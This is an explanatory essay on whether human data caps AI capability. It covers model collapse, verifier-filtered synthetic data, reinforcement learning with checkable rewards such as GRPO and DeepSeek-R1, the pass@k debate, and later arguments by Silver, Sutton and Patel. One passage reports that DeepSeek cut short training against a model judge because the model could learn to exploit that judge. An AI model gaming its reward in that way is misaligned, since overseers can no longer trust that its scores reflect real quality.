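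*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves collapse for normal distributions when synthetic data replace real data completely, but adds that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome. This sounds like the opposite of the earlier claim, but both can be true, because one is about whether error grows without limit and the other is about whether it keeps falling. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) similarly distinguishes mitigating collapse, where later models level off below the first, from preventing it, where they are at least as good. At the time, researchers knew of no closed loop that fully prevented collapse without outside knowledge.

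### Selecting what to learn from

That outside knowledge can come from a verifier, which is anything that separates good outputs from bad ones. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on a problem with exact answers. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The model's first answer was within 1 percent of the truth for 20.2 percent of test matrices. When the model generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate 60.4 percent of the time. But the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was that accurate only 19.2 percent of the time, so selecting by the model's own probabilities did no better than taking its first answer.

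Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the first model's answers. A model trained on 10 million unchecked answers, fifty times the original number of examples, was worse than the model that had produced them. When a perfect verifier kept only the answers within 1 percent of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

A verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the generator is wrong with probability *p*, and the verifier keeps a correct answer with probability *φ* and a wrong one with probability *ψ*. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones among those it keeps if

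$$(1-p)\,\varphi > p\,\psi, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<\frac{1}{1+\psi/\varphi}$$

If the generator is wrong 80 percent of the time and the verifier keeps all the correct answers and a tenth of the wrong ones, 100 answers yield 20 correct examples and 8 wrong ones. If the verifier keeps half of the wrong answers, there are 40 wrong examples. Feng and colleagues prove that a simple model trained on unlimited data to answer yes-or-no questions switches abruptly from always right to always wrong when the wrong examples begin to outnumber the correct ones.

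Feng and colleagues also tested news summaries, which have no single correct answer. They trained Llama 2, a Meta language model, on an eighth of a collection of human-written summaries and then had it summarise every article in the collection. The perfect verifier kept the eighth of Llama 2's summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. A model trained on that selection did better than a model trained on all the human summaries. Llama 3, a newer model, wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections from Llama 2's summaries were about as useful as random ones. Llama 2 did improve by selecting from its own summaries, which they attribute to the new articles it was given to summarise.

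The inequality behind the recycling claim still holds in all these cases, but a verifier gives the new training set a second source. With *V* standing for whatever the verifier contributes, the limit becomes

$$I(K;S)\;\le\; I(K;\,H,V)$$

Picking one of 50 candidate answers can add up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information per question. In the eigenvalue experiment, the perfect verifier had to compute the right answer itself to do this, but many problems are easier to check than to solve. Suppose a model finds the factors of a large number once in fifty attempts. A pocket calculator can't factor the number, but it can multiply each proposed pair to show which attempt succeeded. Training on the successes makes the model better at factoring, without anyone having to know the answers beforehand. If the model never succeeds, though, there are no correct answers to train on.

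### Synthetic data in practice

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes the same pattern at a much larger scale. Smaller versions of the model improved at programming when trained on output from a more able one, but training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on its own output did not help and could make it worse. Meta then had the model write solutions and tests for them, ran the code, and returned any errors to the model for correction. This produced about a million programming dialogues for training. The check was imperfect because the model also wrote the tests, but running the code added information that the model had not supplied, namely whether each program ran and passed.

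Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, largely on synthetic data, much of it generated by GPT-4o. Microsoft reported that Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. This counts against a simple version of the recycling claim, that a student model cannot surpass its teacher. It is weaker evidence against the full claim, because the training data also included human text and the developers put a great deal of work into choosing topics and filtering answers.

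Developers now produce synthetic data on an industrial scale. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which presents an NVIDIA framework for generating such data, cites a guide to generating trillions of tokens and a description of invented personas that NVIDIA uses in training its Nemotron models. NVIDIA bases the American personas on real population statistics, which also brings in outside information. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers goes further by having a model produce and check new material throughout training.

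Recent research on collapse mostly treats it as a risk to manage. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data, and surveys ways to avoid it in other cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes continued use of human data as the standard precaution. *Context Collapse* (2026) also says that carefully accumulating data can prevent the worst outcomes, but it treats synthetic data as a problem for scaling.

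Some of the damage is hard to see in an average score. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) used a method from educational testing to estimate which school mathematics skills an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had mastered. After training on accumulated synthetic data, the model was better at skills it already had and worse at those it had barely learned. *Position* (2026) warns of a similar effect for languages with little text online. Their words and phrases are rare in the training data and so are among the first to disappear. Filters can make this worse if they misclassify unusual but authentic writing as machine output.

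### What collapse implies about human level

The mathematics of model collapse doesn't depend on whether people produced the original data. If a model learned from games the chess engine Stockfish played against itself, and each later model learned only from the unchecked games of the one before, the models would gradually lose Stockfish's rarer moves too. Collapse is a decline from the starting level, which could be far below or far above human level, so it can't explain why progress would stop at human level in particular.

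Measures of collapse track how closely a model matches the original data, which can differ from how capable it is. In the example of Australia's capital, the model that almost always answers Canberra has lost nearly all the variety in what people write, but its answer is right. Losing rare text does harm when that text is correct, however. Galileo's arguments were a tiny part of what had been written by 1633, and unfiltered copying would tend to remove them before the majority view.

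The recycling claim is therefore right about a closed loop in which models learn from their own unselected output. Such a loop has no source of new facts about the world and no reliable way to select better answers, and keeping the original data in the training set only stops the models from getting much worse. The claim fails once a verifier outside the model helps decide what the next model learns. How much a model can improve then depends on the verifier. A proof checker or a calculator can confirm results that no person has found, whereas a verifier that compares summaries with human-written ones rewards a model only for getting closer to what people wrote.

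## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, 2024 to 2026

Feng and colleagues used a verifier once, to filter a finished set of answers. In reinforcement learning (RL) on verifiable rewards, the verifier keeps running while the model trains. From late 2024 this method produced large gains in mathematics and programming, which started a dispute over whether the gains reflected new abilities or ones the models had already learned from human text.

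### A score that does not depend on what people write

Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a model gives answer *y* to problem *x*, and let *r*(*x*,*y*) be 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Training tries to maximise the model's average chance of passing:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\Big]$$

Cross-entropy loss compares the model with *p*, the frequencies with which people write each continuation, but a checker's score does not depend on *p*. Suppose a checker for the question about Australia's capital accepts only Canberra. The model that puts nearly all its probability on Canberra scores highest, at 0.98, although it had the worst cross-entropy loss of the three. The model that copies the writers' frequencies scores 0.50, and the one that favors Sydney scores 0.25.

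The problems people set can still limit the training. If the program checks the model's answer against an answer key, someone had to solve the problem first. The model may become more reliable than anyone at such problems, but it is rewarded only for results somebody already knew. Proof checkers and game rules avoid this limit because they can check results nobody knew beforehand.

Go is the best-known precedent. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate strong human players by predicting their moves in about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, used no human games. It started with random moves, and the rules of Go determined who had won. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same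 design on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after a day of training.

AlphaGo Zero learned through self-play, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was, and it had both wins and losses to learn from from the start. Most training of language models lacks this advantage. A model that attempts a hard theorem, for example, may fail every time and have no successes to learn from.

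### One training step

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its best-known models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). "Policy" is the RL term for how a system chooses what to do. Each step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
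4. Training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Other results give different advantages:

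| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when few of the answers to that question are correct. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

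An answer's advantage applies to every token in it, so a pointless step in a correct answer also becomes more likely. But over many attempts, the steps that tend to lead to success gain the most. The training objective also includes clipping, which removes the incentive to change probabilities by more than a set ratio at once, and a penalty on KL divergence, which discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model.

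### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. It had used RL to train the model to reason at length in writing before answering, but published little about the method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, whose weights anyone could download, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The paper also describes R1-Zero, which is more relevant to the imitation objection. DeepSeek applied GRPO to the 671-billion-parameter V3-Base without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. One reward came from programs that compared the model's final answers in mathematics with the correct ones and ran its code against tests. A second reward required the model only to mark off its reasoning from its answer. DeepSeek accepted the imitation-only claim and chose this approach to get past the cap, because it thought that models which copy human reasoning are "inherently capped" by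 the human examples.

The AIME is an invitational mathematics contest for strong American school students, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On the 2024 problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 percent at the start of RL to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7 percent. DeepSeek originally reported 71.0 percent for a single answer, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes as comparable to OpenAI's o1-0912. R1-Zero scored well above the average contestant, which is a much lower standard than the best contestants. Its answers also grew to thousands of tokens during training, as it began to check its steps and try alternatives.

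Despite its name, R1-Zero's method is closer to AlphaGo's than to AlphaGo Zero's, because V3-Base had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text contained many examples of reasoning, and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Only the RL stage, therefore, lacked human worked solutions.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began by fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples. The model scored 59.0 percent on the AIME after this stage, 74.0 percent after RL, and 79.8 percent after further rounds of fine-tuning and RL.

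R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts, 512 in each of 10,400 steps. A pass-or-fail check supplies at most one bit per attempt, or less than 0.7 megabytes in all, which is tiny compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain its base model. This doesn't show that RL can only select among abilities the base model already has, because a small number of results doesn't by itself limit what a system can learn. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run consisted of 4.9 million games, each with a single result, but it learned more from each game by searching ahead before every move and training on what the search found.

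### Does RL create ability or bring it out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 percent. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, pass@256 is about 23 percent. The measure helps separate problems a model seldom solves from problems it cannot solve. If RL creates new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

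Yue and colleagues compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, with their RL-trained versions. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL versions scored higher when *k* was small, but the starting models overtook them as *k* grew, in mathematics usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's results changed over the course of RL on 821 competition problems that were not in its RL training set.

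| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After RL, the chance of solving a problem on one attempt nearly tripled, but the share of problems solved at least once over repeated attempts fell by five points. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model also assigned high probability to solutions that the RL version wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had also made them lose some others.

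A model can also learn from the output of a more able one, which is called distillation. In the same study, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat the base model at every value of *k*. Imitation had widened the range of problems a model could solve where RL had not, although much of DeepSeek-R1's own ability came from RL.

These experiments used fairly small models and short training, and Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. Some of their results are less negative than the summary. Models trained with three of the six RL algorithms they compared slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the 821 problems, and pass@128 rose a little when the model wrote 32 answers per question during training instead of 8. The evidence that RL did not widen the range of problems the models could solve by much is therefore stronger than the evidence that RL must narrow that range.

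A high pass@256 also doesn't mean that a base model can answer the question, since someone still has to pick the correct answer out of the 256 samples. In Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment, the model's own probabilities didn't help identify it. Without a checker, a user's results will be much closer to pass@1, which RL greatly improves.

### Lucky answers

Pass@k can also give credit for guessing. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was correct too. Under this stricter rule, an RL version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored higher than the base model at every *k* up to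 1,024.

They also prove that GRPO can favour sound reasoning even though the program checks only the final answer. The main condition is that sound reasoning leads to the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning. For example, suppose 20 percent of attempts are sound, and sound attempts reach the correct answer 90 percent of the time and unsound ones 10 percent. In a large group, sound attempts then have an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones about −0.36.

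The experiment relied on another language model to judge the reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked its judgements by hand, but the judge was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and might favour the way RL-trained models write. Yue and colleagues had themselves read a base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it solved in less than 5 percent of its attempts, and for 24 of them they found at least one sound solution. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Lucky answers probably inflate the base models' scores on short-answer mathematics, but they can't explain the whole result.

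### ProRL and longer training

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, was another reply. Wen and colleagues report that its developers suspected earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped before the models could explore properly. The developers started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and modified GRPO to keep its answers varied over a long run. For example, they periodically replaced the reference copy so that the KL penalty did not hold the model close to its starting point. They reported that RL extended what the model could do on tasks it had been bad at, including puzzles with letters arranged on a grid.

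In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL's models on about 3,400 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. Several of the researchers work at NVIDIA, so the test was not fully independent. The newer of the two ProRL models they tested solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed every attempt at 175 that the starting model did solve. Only 9 of the 48 were in mathematics.

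The results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier ProRL model was right 96 percent of the time on its first attempt, against 12 percent for the starting model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28 percent on the first attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had 30 percent and the starting model 40. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. These last results support NVIDIA's claim, though they are a small part of what Wu and colleagues tested.

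The comparison also understates RL's total contribution to the model. ProRL's starting model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it already had abilities that came partly from RL.

### Problems the starting model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a skill that a model clearly lacked. They turned *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots, into a new programming language. In one family of problems, the program had to accept only robots whose coloured tape contained a given pattern. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. If every attempt was equally likely to succeed, 12,800 failures would mean the success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

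Ordinary GRPO failed, as the formula predicts, because every answer in every group had a reward of zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for another 450 steps and then jumped, and the final model solved the whole family of problems.

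This is the clearest evidence that RL can give a language model a skill it lacked for practical purposes. The partial credit was essential, however, and people had written the problems so that a program could award it. Sun and colleagues also tested RL-trained models on changed problems in a simulation of bouncing balls. The models handled harder versions and some combinations of familiar features, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics, where RL left accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

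Studies of whether RL teaches models to combine skills have had different results, apparently because they trained models on different kinds of problems. In *OMEGA*, models that had learned two skills separately usually failed at problems that needed both. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 7 + 5. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on, and expressions with unfamiliar structures. Every Countdown problem requires combining operations, so the training rewarded models for doing so.

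*Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each part needs the answer to the one before. RL on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had first seen worked examples with two parts, but not at all if it had seen only single problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems instead of single ones raised accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 percent for a 30-billion-parameter model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising the skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks.

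### Why a model gains some problems and loses others

Other 2026 research asks why RL costs a model some of the problems it could already solve. Nothing in the objective requires it. Wu and colleagues write the objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution *q*. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\; q(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

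This multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor, *e*^(1/λ), so in theory no problem gets harder. With λ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which raises a success rate of one in a million to about 2 percent.

During training, the model learns from small groups of answers to each problem. A problem it solves 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of counting as solved in 256 attempts, but a group of eight answers has a 92 percent chance of containing no success. When that happens, the model learns nothing from the problem, while training on easier ones keeps changing the weights it needs to solve it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that these rarely solved problems are the ones models tend to stop solving during RLVR (RL with verifiable rewards). It proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them.

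Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can make real gains even as its pass@256 falls. Once a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100 percent, so further training on the problem can't improve it but can still make the model's answers less varied. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

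When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO would learn nothing from such a group, but a method that scores a wrong answer −1, without comparing it with the group's mean, can still make failed answers less likely. They also found that ordinary RL let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. This counts against the view that RL never enables a model to solve new problems, but 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 0.2 percent success rate would have a 60 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts.

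*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started from a base model checkpoint that had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. It suggests that this fine-tuning is usually why RL finds nothing new. But Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics experiments. Those base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the RL versions, so a test that stops at 32 may be too short.

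Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute both the gains and the losses to how strongly early training shapes a network. They trained a small network to classify images, with some classes much rarer than others, then applied GRPO. RL on the rare classes at first increased the number of images the network could classify within *k* attempts, but the number fell as the network forgot the common classes. A network that began RL with random weights did not show this decline. They also found that RL left the internal features of language models almost unchanged. They conclude that training on hard problems extends a model's abilities, but that forgetting hides this in subjects the model already knew well, such as mathematics.

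*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also concludes that RL changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models token by token and found that RL mostly changes the ranking of tokens that were already plausible under the base model, and rarely promotes very unlikely ones.

Reordering plausible tokens can still greatly change how often a model gets a whole answer right. Suppose a proof has 20 decisive points, and at each one the base model gives the right token a probability of 10 percent. It would complete the proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If RL raises each probability to 90 percent, the model succeeds about 12 percent of the time. RL has then only promoted tokens that were already plausible, but nobody could have got the proof by sampling the base model repeatedly. RL might also never find the proof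 if it rewards only complete proofs, because the base model would practically never produce one.

Whether RL creates ability or brings it out therefore depends partly on what those words mean. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a trivial sense it could produce all its later answers from the start. The same was true of AlphaGo Zero, which could have played any legal game by chance when its moves were random. The practical question is whether anyone could have got the same results without RL. As far as anyone can tell, this was impossible for the *Manufactoria* problems, but most of the mathematics problems in these studies could have been solved with a few hundred or a few thousand attempts and an answer key.

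### What the gains do to the objection

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers shows that a limit on imitation does not imply a limit on language models. R1-Zero was a language model with the same type of network as before and text as its only output, but it was no longer trained to match people's answers. Its results also count against LeCun's argument that errors must accumulate until long answers fail. R1-Zero became more accurate as its answers grew longer, apparently because it had learned to find and correct its mistakes.

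People who hold the imitation-only claim can accept all of this. Cotton-Barratt had named training on a measure of success as a way past the ceiling. Such a measure isn't always available. DeepSeek, for example, had no reliable check for writing, so it used another model's judgements as the reward. It limited this to the last 400 steps of R1's training, because with more steps the model could learn to exploit the judge.

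Either answer to the pass@k dispute creates a problem for defenders of the imitation-only claim. If RL only brings out abilities the base model already has, then predicting human text produced the abilities behind R1-Zero's AIME score, and any ceiling on imitation is at least that high. If RL creates those abilities, the ceiling may be lower and the claim is easier to defend, but it matters less because developers can use RL to get past the ceiling.

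None of these studies tests the imitation-only claim itself, which concerns how a base model compares with the best people. They compare models before and after RL, on problems that people can solve. Testing the claim would take a very large model trained only on human writing, and a way to draw out its abilities without adding a check on its answers. The first condition is now hard to meet, because ordinary web pages, like those V3-Base learned from, include answers written by models whose training went beyond imitation.

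## How the objection was restated after reinforcement learning, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 developers were training language models partly on whether their answers were right, so it was no longer accurate to object that the models only imitated people. Some people who still expected a ceiling said that human data limits any system that learns from it. Others said that the limit comes from the lack of a way to check most of the work people do.

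### From language models to human data

In April 2025, in a chapter for a forthcoming MIT Press book, Silver and Sutton attributed the limit to human data rather than to the models themselves. They saw AlphaProof and DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning as early signs of the change they wanted, and thought that existing technology, with the right algorithms, already provided a strong enough basis for superhuman agents. They expected the best human data in mathematics, programming and science to run out soon, and wrote that progress from training on it was "demonstrably slowing", though they gave no measurements. They also expected an improving model to outgrow any fixed method of producing synthetic data.

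They wanted to replace human data with data from the agent's own actions. A chatbot usually answers a request and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. The agent they describe would learn continuously for months or years, act through computers and laboratory equipment, and get its rewards from the results of its actions.

The argument depends on the difference between judging an action in advance and measuring its results. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what experts already appreciate. If someone instead eats the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward depends on the result, so an agent could discover a recipe that every expert would have rejected. Both scores come from people, so Silver and Sutton's objection is narrower than "human data" suggests. They object to opinions formed before anyone knows the outcome. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime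 Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates this with a move AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol in 2016. The experts commenting on the game were sure it was a mistake, but it later proved a key to AlphaGo's victory. If they had rated AlphaGo's moves during training, they might have taught it not to play that one.

A general assistant can't have one fixed reward, because its users want different things. Silver and Sutton suggest using a second network to pick the measurements that matter for each request. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user is. The assistant would then learn mostly from these measurements, guided by a little human feedback.

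They also think a model trained to reason as people do will inherit people's errors. An agent that had learned from human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have used spirits to explain a physical problem, and people got past such explanations by running experiments. They write that without contact with the world, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". This is the missing-knowledge claim, and like Gopnik's version, it applies to any learner that cannot run experiments.

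### Whether to start from imitation at all

The April chapter allowed for language models as a starting point, but Sutton rejected that idea in September of that year. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked him why RL couldn't build on them, suggesting that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so some of its attempts succeed and RL can reinforce them. Sutton replied that prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth, and that next-token prediction has no truth to guess at because it doesn't define the right thing to say. He said a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that it doesn't change in response to unexpected events.

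Sutton's claim about prediction goes too far, since predicting text that records outcomes, such as measured rainfall, means predicting what happened in the world. His claim about what happens after training is better supported, since developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replied that a whole system can keep learning even if the language model inside it does not.

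Sutton conceded that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add learning later. He based his objection on the history of AI, which he had summed up in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers who built in human knowledge did well at first, became attached to it and then lost to methods that used more computation. He admitted that he was speculating about why. AlphaGo Zero's defeat of AlphaGo fits the pattern, but self-play gave AlphaGo Zero early successes that most problems don't offer.

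Patel published his reply in October as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He argued that imitation and RL are continuous with each other, and called imitation ["short horizon RL"]: each token is a complete episode. The comparison is nearly exact. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 when its token matches the writer's token *y*, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is *q*(*y*), the probability it gives to *y*. Next-token training raises the logarithm of that probability instead, and the two gradients (the directions in which training changes the weights) are related by

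$$\nabla \log q(y)=\frac{\nabla q(y)}{q(y)}$$

For a single token, next-token training and the one-token version of RL push the weights in the same direction, but next-token training pushes harder when the model gave the token a low probability. The methods differ when the text comes from many writers. In the example of Australia's capital, the one-token version of RL would learn to answer Canberra every time, because that is the most common continuation, while next-token training would learn to give each answer as often as the writers do. But in both cases the score measures agreement with a person, which is what Sutton was complaining about, so the comparison doesn't answer his objection.

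Patel's better argument is that RL has to start from a model that sometimes succeeds, and training on human text provides one. If a proof takes 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, a network that picks tokens at random would write that proof about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, so RL would have nothing to reinforce. A model that has read human proofs might succeed once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough to learn from. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were not a dead end for civilisation. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors along Sutton's lines. If he is right, the limit on human data is real but comes too late to matter much.

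### Two companies built on the restated objection

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to a person Kahn spoke to. Investors put $1.1 billion into the company in April, at a valuation of $5 billion. By September it had recruited six people it calls cofounders (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II.

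Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the company's method as avoiding imitation entirely, with no pre-training and no human data, only an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". They are partners at Sequoia Capital, which co-led the April funding round, so they have a stake in the idea. *The Superlearner*, by Index Ventures, another investor, adds that the system would eventually rediscover human inventions such as language and mathematics and then go beyond them.

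As evidence, Huang and Lin cite DeepMind's Go program, which rose from about 3,700 Elo points to more than 5,000 when it was trained without human games. With a gap that large, the stronger version should win over 99.9 percent of games. But AlphaGo Zero, the version trained without human games, also had a new network design, so the change in training can't explain the whole rise. DeepMind's comparison of two networks of the same design is better evidence, and it also favored training without human games. It is harder to say whether the result carries over to subjects without complete rules.

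People also have to build the environment in which the agent learns, and Sutton, Silver's co-author, has given a reason to doubt that they can do it well. In 2026 he and Khurram Javed, a former student, founded Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they discuss what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it because it contains many other minds. They argue that any simulation of the world is "microscopic" by comparison, so an agent should learn in the real world and build its own simulators, which it can correct when they are wrong.

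Javed restated the recycling claim by arguing that people have to decide which synthetic data is worth producing. For example, before a drone can be trained to steer by echolocation, as a bat does, an expert must work out what its training data should look like. An interviewer objected that several companies had trained self-driving cars mainly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had kept correcting those simulations whenever the cars met something unexpected on a real road. The argument describes driving well but does not fit mathematics, where a proof checker can sort the data.

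Javed objects less to language models than Sutton did in 2025. He told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pre-training as they like, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. But updating a network on one new example at a time damages what it has already learned. Oak Lab proposes two changes to prevent this. Each weight gets its own learning rate, tiny for most weights, so that a new example changes only the few that matter. Training also keeps adding units with new random weights, to replace the random variety that an ordinary network gradually loses. Javed thinks this could work for language models trained that way from the beginning. If so, the limit would come from freezing the weights, and a model that started with human text could still exceed it.

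Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and left to found Core Automation, also regards continual learning as one of the last missing pieces, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. According to the same article, some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still think language models can go a long way.

None of this gives a date by which learning without human data should have worked. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, thinks Ineffable's first result will most likely involve games or simulated environments (33 percent), followed by mathematics (18 percent) and software agents (10 percent). It puts the chance of no result by the end of 2028 at 23 percent. A win in a new game would add little to the evidence from AlphaZero, but a system that invented something like language without learning from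 human text would be very strong evidence for Silver's view.

### Slow learners and another route to superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever also shifted his focus from imitation to learning. In 2023 he had told Patel that a good enough predictor might work out what an exceptionally wise person would do. When he returned to the podcast in November 2025, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this their most fundamental problem. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought current models were like the first, but more extreme. He suspected that developers made the problem worse by designing RL tasks to resemble the tests they wanted models to do well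 on.

A system that generalises poorly may need a hundred times as much practice as a person, but it can still surpass everyone if practice is plentiful, as it is in competitive programming. Poor generalisation limits how capable the system can become in work where practice is scarce. Sutskever himself expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, within five to 20 years.

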